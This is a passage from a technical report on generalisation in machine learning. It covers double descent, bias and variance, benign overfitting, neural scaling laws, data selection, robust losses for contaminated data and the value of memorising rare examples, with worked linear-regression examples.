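Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues extended the finding to modern networks in *Deep Double Descent* (2019). In an experiment that *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) reproduces, they trained ResNet18 networks, a standard type of image classifier, on CIFAR-10 for up to 4,000 epochs (passes through the data), after deliberately making 15% of the training labels wrong. They found double descent both as networks grew and as a single network trained for longer. According to *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* (2025), Nakkiran and colleagues found that every form of double descent they saw was strongest when the training labels were noisy.

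Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026), in *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, studied double descent over training time. They trained three fully connected networks, with three, five and seven layers, on CIFAR-10 with 30% wrong labels. For about the first 100 epochs, the largest network learned only the correctly labelled images. It then fitted the wrong labels too, and its test loss rose until about epoch 7,000 before falling again. The two smaller networks eventually fitted the training labels just as well but showed no second descent in a million epochs, so exact fitting was not enough to produce one.

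### Bias and variance as a network widens

Test error alone does not show whether bias or variance causes the peak. Yang, Yu and colleagues measured both in their CIFAR-10 experiment, training each model on 25,000 examples. They used ResNet34, a 34-layer image classifier, and varied its width from 2 to 64 (the standard width is 16).

The bias fell steadily as the networks widened, as the classical account predicts, while the variance rose and then fell. Because the variance was small compared with the bias, the test error fell with width and there was no double descent. Yang and colleagues found the same pattern in bias and variance with other architectures and three other image datasets.

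Double descent appeared only with label noise. Each model in these runs was trained on 10,000 examples, and each training label had a 10% or 20% chance of being replaced with a random class. The noise raised the peak in variance enough to outweigh the falling bias. The comparison run without noise also used 10,000 examples, so the smaller training set did not cause the double descent.

This explains why double descent is common in some experiments and absent from others. The test error depends on which of two curves is larger:

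- If bias dominates throughout, the error falls steadily as the network widens.
- If variance dominates throughout, the error rises and then falls. Yang and colleagues saw this when they trained with cross-entropy.
- If bias dominates in small networks and variance near its peak, the error shows double descent.

Weaker regularisation raised variance, and smaller training sets raised both bias and variance. Deeper networks had lower bias and higher variance, but the variance differed by only about 0.01, so the error usually fell with depth. Bias and variance therefore still traded off as depth increased, but not as width increased beyond the variance peak.

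Yang and colleagues also explained the variance curve with a simplified linear network, and their explanation differs from the one for least squares. The network's first layer has fixed random weights, so it passes on only p random combinations of the d input features. With almost unlimited data and very little regularisation, the network misses a share 1 − p/d of the signal. This splits into a squared bias of (1 − p/d)² and a variance of (p/d)(1 − p/d), as the unlearned signal does in the linear example. The variance is greatest at p = d/2, far below the number of examples, and comes entirely from the random first layer because the data are effectively unlimited. A variance peak can therefore occur without an interpolation threshold. The ResNet34 measurements do not separate the effect of the training data from that of the initial weights, so they cannot show which mechanism applied.

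### Is the second descent a matter of counting?

Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023) argue in *A U-turn on Double Descent* that the double-descent curves for trees, boosting and linear regression do not contradict the classical U-shape, because each curve combines two different ways of adding parameters on one axis.

Trees are the clearest case. Belkin and colleagues first increased the number of leaves in a single tree, which makes it more flexible. A tree cannot have more leaves than there are training examples, so they added further parameters by averaging a growing number of full-sized trees, which reduces variance. Curth and colleagues varied the number of leaves and the number of trees separately. Test error followed a U-shaped or L-shaped curve as the number of leaves grew, and an L-shaped curve as the number of trees grew. By switching from adding leaves to adding trees earlier,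 they could move the peak in test error or remove it.

The switch is less obvious in linear regression, because the user only adds features. Curth and colleagues prove that the minimum-norm solution is equivalent to finding the n directions in which the training inputs vary, without using the labels, and then fitting ordinary least squares to those directions. Past the threshold, extra features improve the directions but add no weights to fit. When Curth and colleagues fixed the number of directions below n and then added features, the error still fell a second time, even though these models never fitted the training data exactly. They could also create several peaks in the error by alternating between adding directions and adding features.

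They then replaced the raw parameter count with an effective one. Each of these models predicts with a weighted sum of the training labels, Σᵢ sᵢ(x) yᵢ, and the effective number of parameters is

$$p_{\text{eff}} = n \cdot \text{average over test inputs of } \sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i(x)^2$$

When they plotted test error against this number, the double-descent curves folded back into U-shapes.

The linear example provides a test of this argument. Its weights sᵢ do not depend on the labels, so the variance due to label noise is σ² times the sum of the squared weights. The effective number of parameters is therefore 100 times the label-noise column of the table: 102 at 50 features, 1,000 at 90, 1,111 at 110 and 11 at 1,000. The model with 1,000 features is as sensitive to label noise as ordinary least squares with about 10 features. Curth and colleagues are right that the raw parameter count is a poor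 guide to how much a model can overfit.

However, the folded curves are weaker evidence than they look. In this example the effective number is proportional to the noise variance, so plotting error against it moves the models near the threshold to the far right of the graph, and a peak in variance can never appear as a peak. The effective number also does not determine the error. Least squares with 10 features has an error of 0.11, whereas the model with 1000 features has an error of 1.01 because it fails to learn most of the signal. Curth and colleagues allow for this by drawing a separate U-shaped curve for each setting of the second kind of parameter.

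The experiments that move the peak are more convincing. They show that the second descent comes from a reduction in variance that usually begins at the threshold, not from exact fitting itself. The curve is still real, since someone who keeps adding features to unregularised least squares will reach the peak at p = n without having decided to switch anything.

Curth and colleagues leave deep networks out of their argument. Yang and colleagues changed only the width of their networks and still found that the variance rose and then fell, so any second axis would have to change along with width.

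### Large networks

Double descent has been much harder to find in the largest networks. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, point out that it generally does not appear in studies of how language models and vision transformers improve with size. They suggest this is because of regularisation, including implicit regularisation from stopping training early. They conclude that double descent is of little practical concern, though still useful for testing theories.

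Another possible reason is that some large networks never reach the threshold. Belkin and colleagues estimate that fitting ImageNet exactly, with its roughly one million images and one thousand classes, may require a billion parameters, which is more than many networks trained on it have. Those networks would still be on the classical side of the curve.

Neither explanation implies that a larger model is always better. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against reading double descent that way, because the cleanest results are for one estimator with equally scaled features.

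### Exact fitting in diffusion models

Exact fitting seriously harms diffusion models, which generate images. Training adds random noise to each image, and the network learns to predict that noise. To generate a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step. Each step is a regression problem, but large diffusion models may not recover after the peak as other networks do.

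Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026), in *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models*, trained diffusion models with 29,000 to 240 million parameters on between 512 and 8,192 small greyscale photographs of faces, using a fixed number of noisy copies of each photograph. They also solved a simpler model mathematically. As the networks grew, the test loss fell, rose to a peak and fell again, but it settled above its first minimum. The variance fell after the peak, as in regression, but the bias had started to rise before the peak and stayed high.

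The bias rises because the function that minimises the training loss is not the ideal one. When a little noise is added to an image of a face, the ideal prediction takes into account every face that could have produced the noisy image. But usually only one of the n training images is close to the noisy one, so the prediction that minimises the training loss points back to that training image. A small network has to generalise because it cannot represent such a detailed function, but a very large one can, so it reproduces its training images. More parameters cannot reduce this bias because they bring the network closer to the wrong target.

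The effect of overfitting depends on m, the number of noisy copies of each training image. In the simpler model, the loss starts to rise when the number of parameters per pixel is about n, the number of training images, but it peaks only at about n × m. Overfitting was harmless with one copy per image but harmful with two. In practice, training draws new noise on every pass through the data, so m can be about 2,000. The peak then lies at very large model sizes, and practitioners see only the rising part of the curve before it.

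Regularisation again removed the peak. When Urfin and colleagues stopped training at the point of lowest test loss, the loss fell steadily with network size, and the large networks beat every fully trained smaller one. They used a single dataset and networks much smaller than the best current ones, so the location of the peak in commercial image generators is uncertain.

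## How the amount and spread of the data change the trade-off

A model of fixed size also crosses the interpolation threshold when its training set grows. It starts with more parameters than examples and ends with fewer, so the peak in test error can appear as data are added.

### When more examples raise the error

Take the linear model from the previous section with 100 features, noise variance 1 and a signal of size 1. The same formulas, applied to a growing training set, give:

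| Examples n | Unlearned signal | Label noise | Error | Error with the best ridge penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 1.01 | 0.95 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 1.02 | 1.52 | 0.78 |
| 90 | 0.10 | 10.00 | 10.10 | 0.65 |
| 110 | 0 | 11.11 | 11.11 | 0.59 |
| 200 | 0 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 0.41 |
| 1000 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

Going from 50 to 90 examples raises the error from about 1.5 to about 10. With 200 examples, the error falls only to about 1, the same as that of a model that always predicts zero.

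Nakkiran (2019), in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*, isolated this effect, known as sample-wise double descent. The paper's main example has 1,000 features and a noise variance of only 0.01. The error falls to about 0.19 at 900 examples, climbs to about 1.1 at 990, and returns to 0.19 only after about 1,053. The initial fall is missing from the table above because the noise there is as large as the signal, so every example up to the threshold raises the error.

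In this case, growing the dataset from 50 to 90 examples lowers the squared bias from 0.25 to 0.01 but raises the variance by much more, even though the model stays the same.

Nakkiran also derived the effect of a single extra example. Suppose the model has fitted 90 examples exactly and now receives another. Noise in the new label contributes a variance of 1 to the gap between that label and the model's prediction, and noise that the first 90 labels left in the weights contributes 10. As before, the model must close this gap using only the part of the new input that the other inputs do not span. That part lies in 10 dimensions, and the reciprocal of its squared length averages 1/8. The extra example therefore adds (1 + 10)/8, or about 1.4, to the error from noise, while the model learns another 1% of the signal. Beyond 100 examples the model can no longer fit every label, so new examples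 help to average out the noise.

Neural networks can show the same rise. According to *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021), a medium-sized network trained for a fixed, large number of epochs can do worse than an identical network trained on less data. The effect did not appear at any model size with early stopping.

### Why a tuned penalty removes the rise

The last column of the table falls at every step. Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, proved that this always happens when the inputs are normally distributed with equal variance in every direction. With the best ridge penalty, an extra example never raises the expected error, whatever the values of n, p, the noise and the true weights. The best penalty does not depend on n, and here it is 100 times the sum of squared weights. The error is then the average of

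$$\sum_{i=1}^{100} \frac{1}{s_i^2 + 100}$$

where the s_i are the singular values of the table of training inputs, with zeros for axes that the sample does not reach. A new row in the table can raise a singular value but never lower it, so each term can only shrink. Even an axis with a tiny singular value now costs at most 0.01, which is that axis's share of the signal.

Even with the best regularization penalty, more data can increase the error when some kinds of input are much noisier than others. Nakkiran and colleagues constructed a problem in which 98% of examples are of one kind and always have the label 1, while the other 2% have the label 20 or −20 at random. Each kind has its own feature. Excluding irreducible noise, the error with the best penalty is below 0.157 for one training example and above 0.179 for two. A second example makes the training set more likely to contain the noisy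 kind, and the same penalty must apply to both features, although the clean one needs almost no penalty and the noisy one needs as much as possible.

Nakkiran and colleagues conjectured that tuned ridge regression never gets worse with more data when the inputs have unequal variances but the noise is uniform. Patil and Du (2023) proved this in *Generalized equivalences between subsampling and ridge regularization* for the limit where the number of samples n and the number of features p grow in proportion. Their proof requires only mild conditions and holds even when the true relation is not linear.

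Their proof uses a link between ridge regularisation and throwing data away. Averaging unregularised models fitted to every possible subset of a given size gives a model that behaves like a single ridge model fitted to all the data, with smaller subsets corresponding to larger penalties. With 100 examples and 100 features, one unregularised model fitted to everything has infinite expected error. By Patil and Du's equations, averaging models that are each fitted to about 38 of the 100 examples gives an error of 0.62, the same as using the best ridge penalty. Similarly, 50 examples give a lower error than 90 in the unregularised table because withholding data from an unregularised model acts as a crude penalty.

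Unequal feature variances can also produce more than one peak in the error. Nakkiran and colleagues simulated 30 features, 15 with variance 10 and 15 with variance 1. Without regularisation, the error peaked near 15 examples and again at 30. Around 15 examples, the sample is just large enough to determine the weights of the high-variance features, and the low-variance features are too few to absorb the noise.

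### How weak directions absorb noise

If the data have enough directions in which they vary little, a model can fit noisy labels exactly with almost no increase in test error. This is called benign overfitting, and *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) shows when it occurs in minimum-norm least squares.

Suppose the inputs vary strongly in k directions and weakly in thousands of others, and let S be the sum of the weak variances. The weak part of each training input has a squared length close to S. The weak parts of two different inputs are almost perpendicular, as random vectors in thousands of dimensions usually are. The model can therefore fit the noise in one label by moving its weights along the weak part of that input, which barely changes its predictions for the other training inputs.

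The move also barely changes the prediction for a new input. If the noise in the label is ε, the prediction changes by ε/S times the overlap between the two weak parts, and the variance of that overlap is the sum of the squared weak variances. Adding this up over n examples gives

$$\frac{\sigma^2 n}{S^2}\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i^2 = \sigma^2\,\frac{n}{R_k}$$

Here the λ_i are the variances in descending order, so S is the sum of all those after the k-th, and R_k is one of two "effective ranks" that Bartlett and colleagues defined:

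$$r_k = \frac{S}{\lambda_{k+1}}, \qquad R_k = \frac{S^2}{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i^2}$$

Both count the weak directions, giving less weight to those with smaller variance. If all the weak variances are equal, both are the number of weak directions. If one variance is much larger than the rest, both are close to 1.

The argument above needs r_k to be well above n, since otherwise the largest weak direction dominates and the weak parts are no longer nearly perpendicular. Bartlett and colleagues let k\* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least a constant times n. They proved that label noise then adds, up to constant factors,

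$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{k^*}{n} + \frac{n}{R_{k^*}}\right)$$

The first term is the ordinary error from estimating k\* weights. In the strong directions, the model behaves as if it had a ridge penalty of size S, even with no explicit penalty.

Exact numbers are more useful than bounds for comparing two datasets. Imanov, Turhan and Jafarli (2026), in *A Transport Geometry of Benign Overfitting*, use a standard approximation that works for any set of variances. It first finds a threshold κ that solves

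$$\sum_i \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\kappa} = n$$

and then gives the noise cost as

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{d_2}{n-d_2}, \qquad d_2 = \sum_i \left(\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\kappa}\right)^2$$

Directions with a variance far above κ are learned almost fully, and those far below it are almost ignored.

Suppose two datasets each have 100 examples, noise variance 1, ten strong directions with variance 1, and weak directions whose variances add up to 10.

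| Weak directions | Variance of each | R₁₀ | Noise cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 10,000 | 0.10 |
| 200 | 0.05 | 200 | 1.00 |

The model trained on the first dataset fits all 100 noisy labels exactly, and if the signal lies in the strong directions, its total error is about 0.11. Least squares would achieve the same error using only the ten features that matter. In the second dataset, the weak variance is concentrated in 200 directions, so the weak parts of different inputs overlap more and the noise adds ten times as much error.

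With benign overfitting, if the signal lay in the 10,000 weak directions instead, the model would learn almost none of it. The noise the model fitted will also noticeably affect its predictions unless deployment inputs are weak in those directions too.

More data can end benign overfitting too. With 10,000 examples from the first source, the number of examples nearly equals the number of directions, and the error from noise rises to about 1,000. This is the same sample-wise peak as before, at a much larger n.

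In many datasets, the variances decline gradually instead of falling into two groups. If the i-th variance is 1/i², fitting the noise adds about σ² to the test error at any n. If each variance is 1% smaller than the one before, it adds about 0.59σ² with 100 examples and about 9σ² with 1,000. Imanov and colleagues call overfitting "tempered" when this added error settles at a constant and "catastrophic" when it grows without limit. For a fixed, infinite set of variances, Bartlett and colleagues show that benign overfitting needs a decline only just fast enough for the variances to have a finite sum, such as 1/(i log² i). Benign overfitting is much easier to get when the number of directions is finite but grows faster than n, for example when every feature contains a little independent noise.

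Small changes in the covariance matrix can therefore prevent benign overfitting, but adding a few directions with enormous variance does little harm. Imanov and colleagues constructed pairs of datasets whose covariance matrices become indistinguishable, relative to their overall size, as n grows. The noise cost still vanishes for one dataset and approaches 0.17σ² for the other. In the table above, each direction's variance differs by at most 0.05 between the datasets, while the strong directions have variance 1. By contrast, changing k directions by any amount moves d₂/n by at most 3k/n, because only directions with variances near κ affect the noise cost much.

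It is less clear how far this applies to neural networks. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, illustrate the mechanism by fitting smooth curves with Legendre polynomials, a family of increasingly wiggly functions. In the usual scaling, the wigglier polynomials have smaller variances, so the minimum-norm fit captures the broad shape with the smooth ones and uses the others sparingly to pass through the noisy points. They write that the results carry over almost unchanged to very wide networks whose internal features barely change during training. Bartlett and colleagues, however, treat the extension to deep networks as an open problem, because their theorem assumes that the inputs are built from independent components, and the features of these wide networks are not. Most networks used in practice also learn their features, which changes the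 variances during training.

### How quickly more data reduces the error

Test loss in well-trained neural networks often falls as a power law as the dataset grows. In *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021) distinguish two kinds of scaling, which have different implications for collecting data.

In variance-limited scaling, the model is small compared with the dataset. As n grows, the trained model approaches the best one that its size allows, and the remaining gap shrinks in proportion to 1/n:

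$$L(n) \approx L_\infty + \frac{c}{n}$$

In ordinary least squares with n training examples and p parameters, label noise of variance σ² adds about σ²p/n to the expected error when n is much larger than p. This added error falls as 1/n, which is a power law with an exponent of 1. Bahri and colleagues expect the same exponent whatever the data look like, since it only requires the trained model to depend smoothly on its training sample. They trained networks with roughly 1,000 parameters on many more examples than parameters, and found an exponent close to 1 for several datasets, architectures and loss functions.

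In resolution-limited scaling, the model is large enough to fit all the data, and the limit is how finely the examples cover the range of possible inputs. Suppose the inputs lie on a surface with d dimensions, where d is usually much smaller than the number of input features. The distance from a new input to its nearest training example then shrinks as n^(−1/d). If the model is accurate at the training points and approximately linear between them, its prediction error grows with the square of that distance, so the squared error grows with the fourth power:

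$$L(n) \propto n^{-4/d}$$

Halving the loss takes twice as much data when d is 4, 16 times as much when d is 16, and about 1,000 times as much when d is 40.

Bahri and colleagues tested the 4/d rule by having one network label random inputs and training other networks to imitate it, which let them choose the dimension d. The measured exponents closely matched the rule. The relation between dimension and exponent was less clear for standard image datasets. Merging the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into broader categories left the exponent unchanged, while adding random noise to CIFAR-10 images changed it considerably. The researchers concluded that the exponent depends mainly on the inputs, not on the labelling task.

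Loss falls much faster with more data under the 1/n law, but the law applies only to the part of the loss above the floor. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.12. If the floor is 0.10, doubling the data lowers the loss to 0.11, and more data can never take it below 0.10. If the loss is instead resolution-limited with d = 16, doubling the data lowers it to 0.10, and 1,000 times as much data lowers it to about 0.02. A variance-limited model needs more parameters or a better-suited design before it needs more examples. A resolution-limited model keeps improving with more data, but each further gain takes more data than the last.

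*Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) shows that a linear model is in both regimes at once. Either the data or the model size is always the bottleneck, and error scales with the bottleneck at the slower, data-dependent rate and with the other quantity at the 1/n type of rate. If training a larger model on the same data barely changes the error, the data are probably the bottleneck. Bahri and colleagues consider the resolution-limited case closer to how people train real networks.

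Linear models also link these exponents to the error caused by label noise. If the i-th variance is 1/i^(1+α) and the signal is spread over the directions in proportion to their variances, a large model learns roughly the n strongest directions, so its unlearned signal falls as n^(−α). By the formula that Imanov and colleagues use, fitting noisy labels exactly adds about ασ² to the test error at any n. A steeper decline in the variances therefore makes the unlearned signal shrink faster as clean data are added, but it also increases the error that label noise causes in an unregularised model.

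### When a smaller selected dataset wins

All the results so far concern examples drawn at random from one source. Choosing which examples to keep changes the spread of the data as well as the amount. *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat, 2025) develops a theory of when the benefit of selection outweighs the loss in quantity.

They study a linear classifier with two classes. A labeller, which may be imperfect, assigns the training labels using one straight boundary, while the true labels follow another. This difference in P(y | x) is what this report calls concept shift, although they call it label shift. A selector with a third boundary keeps either hard examples, which lie close to its boundary, or easy ones, which lie far from it. In a variant, it also rejects examples whose labels differ from its own predictions. The angles between the three boundaries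 measure how good the labeller and selector are. A labeller whose boundary is 26 degrees from the true one mislabels about 14% of examples.

Dohmatob and colleagues derived an exact formula for the test error when n and p are both large. They compared training on only the hard examples with training on all the data, for each combination of small or large dataset and accurate or inaccurate labeller. Training on only the hard examples gave a lower error when the dataset was large and the labeller was accurate, but in the other three cases the error was lowest with all the data.

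A simplified version of their setting shows why. Suppose that the labeller and the selector are both perfect and that n is far larger than p. Least squares on all the examples gives a boundary whose squared angle from the true one is about 0.57p/n. Using only the 20% of examples nearest the true boundary reduces this to about 0.036p/n, which is 16 times smaller. Labels there switch from one class to the other over a short distance, so the fitted slope across the boundary is steep, and random errors in the other directions tilt the fitted boundary less.

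Both conditions matter in this calculation:

- Data must be abundant because the selected examples must still greatly outnumber the features. With twice as many examples as features, discarding half would put an unregularised model exactly at the interpolation threshold.
- The labeller must be accurate because its mistakes lie between its boundary and the true one. Keeping hard examples concentrates these mistakes in the training set.

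Dohmatob and colleagues study the case where data are plentiful, the fraction kept is fixed and the selector is excellent. They prove that it is then best to keep hard examples if the labeller is also excellent, and easy examples if the labeller is poor.

The advantage of a smaller, selected dataset depends heavily on the selector. A perfect selector already contains the true boundary, so its choices add information that the unselected dataset lacks. The size of the gain is also uncertain in the simulation where the smaller dataset does better, because the reported settings are inconsistent. They put the selector at different angles to the labeller and to the truth, even though those two coincide in that simulation. Selection can also discard rare cases that a model needs to memorise, which the theory does not consider.

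Dohmatob and colleagues tested the theory on ImageNet. They trained an image classifier, used it to label and select images, and trained a new classifier on the result. When the first classifier had seen 160,000 images, keeping easy examples worked better. When it had seen all 1.2 million, keeping hard examples worked better and came close to matching training on the true labels. Repeatedly retraining on the model's own labels lowered accuracy when they kept every example, but not when they kept only hard, valid ones. The switch from easy to hard examples agrees with the theory. However, the larger first training set also produced a better labeller, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of more data from that of better labels.

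They also apply the theory to language models that learn mathematical reasoning from worked solutions. Other researchers had trained Qwen2.5, a model with 32 billion parameters, on such solutions and tested it on the AIME, an American high-school competition. Before this training, the model scored 16.5% on the 2024 exam. It scored 50.2% after training on 114,000 examples, 53.3% after training on a selected 59,000, and 56.7% after training on 1,000 chosen from those 59,000. The exam has only 30 questions, so the last two scores differ by one question.

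On the hardest AIME questions the ranking reversed, with scores of 28.4% after 1,000 examples and 64.9% after a million. Dohmatob and colleagues explain this by treating the base model as an accurate labeller of typical questions and a poor labeller of the hardest. They proposed this explanation after the results and did not independently measure how accurately the model labels questions. The datasets also came from different sources. The gains did not depend on the number of examples alone, because on the hardest questions 10,000 examples gave 52.1% and 114,000 gave 47.9%.

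## Outliers and rare cases in the training data

Keeping only easy examples is one way to protect against wrong labels. Robust statistical methods instead keep the whole dataset and change the fitting procedure so that a few bad examples cannot distort the model much.

Its usual description of bad data is the contamination model. Each training example comes from the intended distribution P with probability 1 − ε, and from some other distribution Q with probability ε:

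$$P_\varepsilon = (1-\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon Q$$

Contaminated examples can come from any distribution Q, which might produce typing errors, scans of the wrong patient or examples that an attacker wrote. Ordinary label noise averages zero, so its effect fades with enough data, but errors from Q need not average zero. If a tenth of the labels are 100 too high, the average label is 10 too high. Contamination can therefore add bias that more data from the same source will not remove.

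### How much bad data an estimate can withstand

Suppose a nurse records five blood pressure readings: 118, 122, 125, 127 and 133. Both the mean and the median (the middle value) are 125. If the nurse types 1330 instead of 133, the mean rises to 364.4 but the median stays at 125. A larger error could move the mean by any amount. Even two wrong readings would leave the median between 118 and 133, but three could move it to any value.

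The breakdown point is the smallest fraction of the examples that can push an estimate arbitrarily far when replaced with bad ones. It is 1/n for the mean, which approaches zero as the dataset grows, and about 50% for the median. *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics* (2017) explains that 50% is the best possible value, since the clean data need to be in the majority. A high breakdown point is not evidence of accuracy, because an estimator that ignores the data and always gives the same answer has a breakdown point of 1, a trivial exception to the 50% limit that *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017) points out.

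An outlier can also distort the statistics used to detect it. A common check flags any reading more than three standard deviations from the mean. The reading of 1330 is only 1.8 standard deviations away, because it has inflated both the mean and the standard deviation. With five readings, none can be further away than that, however large the error. The same reading is about 400 times as far from the median as a typical one.

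Least squares has the same weakness as the mean. With a single feature and no constant term, the fitted weight is Σxy/Σx², so raising the label of example j by Δ changes the weight by x_jΔ/Σx². One bad label can therefore move the weight arbitrarily far, so the breakdown point is effectively zero. The minimum-norm solution shares this weakness because its weights also depend linearly on the labels.

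### Losses that limit the pull of an outlier

Under squared loss, each example pulls on the fit in proportion to its residual r, the gap between label and prediction. The Huber loss caps that pull at a chosen value δ:

$$L_\delta(r) = \begin{cases} \tfrac{1}{2}r^2 & \text{if } |r| \le \delta \\ \delta\left(|r| - \tfrac{1}{2}\delta\right) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With δ = 5, the Huber estimate for the five readings, including the typing error, is 124.7. It would be the same if the nurse had typed 13300.

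In regression, an example's pull on the weights is its capped residual times its input. The loss does not cap the input, so an example with an extreme input can still dominate. According to *Double descent for least-squares interpolation on contaminated data* (Werner, 2026), the breakdown point of Huber regression is at most 25% and can be arbitrarily close to zero, depending on the inputs.

Two other methods ignore distant examples. The Tukey loss is flat beyond a threshold, so an example whose residual exceeds it does not affect the fit. Least trimmed squares fits only the h examples with the smallest squared residuals, where h is often just over half of the dataset. For the five readings and h = 3, it keeps 122, 125 and 127, which also average 124.7. When there are few features, it can tolerate contamination of almost half the data.

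### When the model fits every example

These methods all rely on large residuals to identify outliers, so they cannot detect any when a model fits every example exactly and all residuals are zero. The Huber loss is then zero, just as the squared loss is. Giving suspicious examples less weight does not help either, because the fit remains exact whatever the weights.

Trimming fails for a related reason. A model with at least h parameters can usually fit any h examples exactly. Every subset of h examples then has a trimmed loss of zero, so the loss doesn't distinguish clean subsets from contaminated ones. Robust losses are useful for large models only if something else, such as a penalty or early stopping, prevents an exact fit.

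### Large least-squares models on contaminated data

Werner tested whether overparameterised least squares needs robust methods. Each simulated dataset had 50 training examples and 50 clean test examples, and only 20 predictors affected the label. The models used between 5 and 5,000 predictors. Werner contaminated 10%, 25% or 50% of the training examples by adding 100 either to the label or to a tenth of the input values. Each simulation was repeated 500 times.

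Bad inputs hardly affected minimum-norm least squares. With bad labels, its test error peaked at 50 predictors and then kept falling up to 5,000 predictors, where it was lower than that of any robust method. Huber regression also improved at large model sizes, but its final error was higher and grew with the contamination. Sparse least trimmed squares, which adds a penalty so that it can fit more predictors than examples, worked with 10% and 25% bad labels. With 50%, its error stayed around 5,000, likely because the shifted and unshifted halves of the data fit equally well. Picking the wrong half in half of the runs, with a squared error of about 100² each time, would give an average error of about 5,000.

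The formulas for minimum-norm least squares explain the fall in error. They apply here with σ² replaced by the average squared error in the labels, which is 1,000 for five bad labels and 5,000 for 25. If the 20 true weights come from a standard normal distribution, the signal has an average size of 20. Leaving out ordinary label noise, the errors are:

| Predictors | Unlearned signal | Added by 5 bad labels | Added by 25 bad labels |
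|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 690 | 3,448 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,020 | 5,102 |
| 500 | 18 | 111 | 557 |
| 5,000 | 19.8 | 10 | 51 |
| Always predict zero | 20 | 0 | 0 |

The largest model fits the bad labels using thousands of irrelevant directions, but it also fails to learn 99% of the signal. A model that always predicts zero would have lower error at every level of contamination. The largest model is robust mostly because its predictions are nearly constant, and a constant predictor has a breakdown point of 1.

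Werner's other results are consistent with this. On clean data with a strong signal, the model with the 20 true predictors had the lowest error. With bad labels, the error curve had no first descent, so it was not a double descent. The benefit of a larger model also disappeared when the inputs averaged 5 instead of 0. Inputs with a large average give the model something close to a constant term, so it can fit labels that are typically 10 to 50 too high. Werner concludes that the least-squares model performs best whether or not the inputs are centred, but the advantage of using many predictors clearly depends on centring.

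The simulation is also narrow. The true function is linear and sparse, the inputs are Gaussian, and the training sets have 50 or 200 examples. Real datasets rarely contain thousands of independent random features unrelated to the label.

### Wrong labels in wide neural networks

Experiments suggest that very large neural networks can be more sensitive to wrong labels than smaller ones. In *Investigating the Impact of Model Width and Density on Generalization*, Xue, Whitecross and Mirzasoleiman (2022) trained image classifiers of increasing width on data with deliberately wrong labels. When enough labels were wrong, the test loss rose again after the second descent, so a network of intermediate width did best. They call this rise the final ascent. On CIFAR-10, it occurred with as few as 20% wrong labels.

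Xue and colleagues traced the rise to variance. In a linear network with a random first layer, they found that the variance due to label noise keeps increasing with width, in proportion to the noise divided by the number of examples. More data should therefore help, and it did when they trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with 60% of the labels wrong. The final ascent appeared when they used a twentieth of the data but not half.

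Stronger regularisation made the final ascent more pronounced, as did two training methods designed to handle wrong labels. Regularisation lowers the loss most at intermediate widths, so the widest networks do worse by comparison.

In Werner's simulation, each new predictor is a fresh random number for every example, so it gives the model another direction in which to fit a bad label. A wider random layer adds no such directions because it only recombines the same inputs. Xue and colleagues also trained real networks, so their result is the better guide for image classifiers, although a randomly flipped class is a milder error than a label that is off by 100.

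### Why rare examples need memorising

Fitting odd labels can be harmless, as benign overfitting shows, and Feldman (2019) argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that it can be necessary. Many datasets have a long tail, meaning that a large share of their examples belong to groups that are each rare. A dataset of bird photographs, for example, includes many species in many poses, and some combinations appear only once.

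Feldman defines how much a training procedure memorises example i as the difference between two probabilities. One is the probability that a model trained on the whole dataset D gets the example's label right. The other is the same probability for a model trained without that example:

$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr[f_D(x_i) = y_i] - \Pr[f_{D\setminus i}(x_i) = y_i]$$

A value near 1 means that the rest of the data gave the model no way to predict the label.

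Suppose a group appears once in a dataset of n examples, and nothing else in the data reveals its label. The group might make up about 1/n of all future inputs, in which case learning its label is worthwhile. It might instead be so rare that it will never appear again. One example cannot show which is true, so a learner that wants the first kind must memorise both. The expected cost of ignoring the example is the expected frequency of a group, given that it appeared exactly once:

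$$\tau_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}{\mathbb{E}[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}$$

Here α is the frequency of a randomly chosen group. Feldman considers 50,000 examples from 50,000 groups under a Zipf distribution, in which the i-th most common group has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are the only ones from their group, and τ₁ is about 0.47/n. A learner that fits none of these examples has an error about 7 percentage points above the best possible, which is about 15% with ten equally common classes.

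The same reasoning applies to some wrong labels. If a group has only one example, that example's label is still the best guess as long as it is more likely to be right than any alternative. In a large group, the other examples show the correct label, so memorising a wrong one is unnecessary and can be harmful.

### Measuring what memorisation is worth

Measuring memorization directly by Feldman's definition would require retraining many times without each example in turn. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, instead trained thousands of networks, each on a random 70% of the data. For every example, they compared the networks that had trained on it with those that had not.

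On ImageNet, about 32% of the training examples had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number at random. The difference is modest, but the memorised examples were more useful than random ones even though they included mislabelled images.

Feldman and Zhang tested this more directly on CIFAR-100. They found 1,015 pairs in which a memorised training image raised accuracy on a particular test image by at least 15 percentage points. Training without those memorised images, which made up at most 2% of the dataset, lowered test accuracy from 76.06% to 73.52%. Nearly all of the loss came from the 888 test images in the pairs, where accuracy fell from 72% to 45%.

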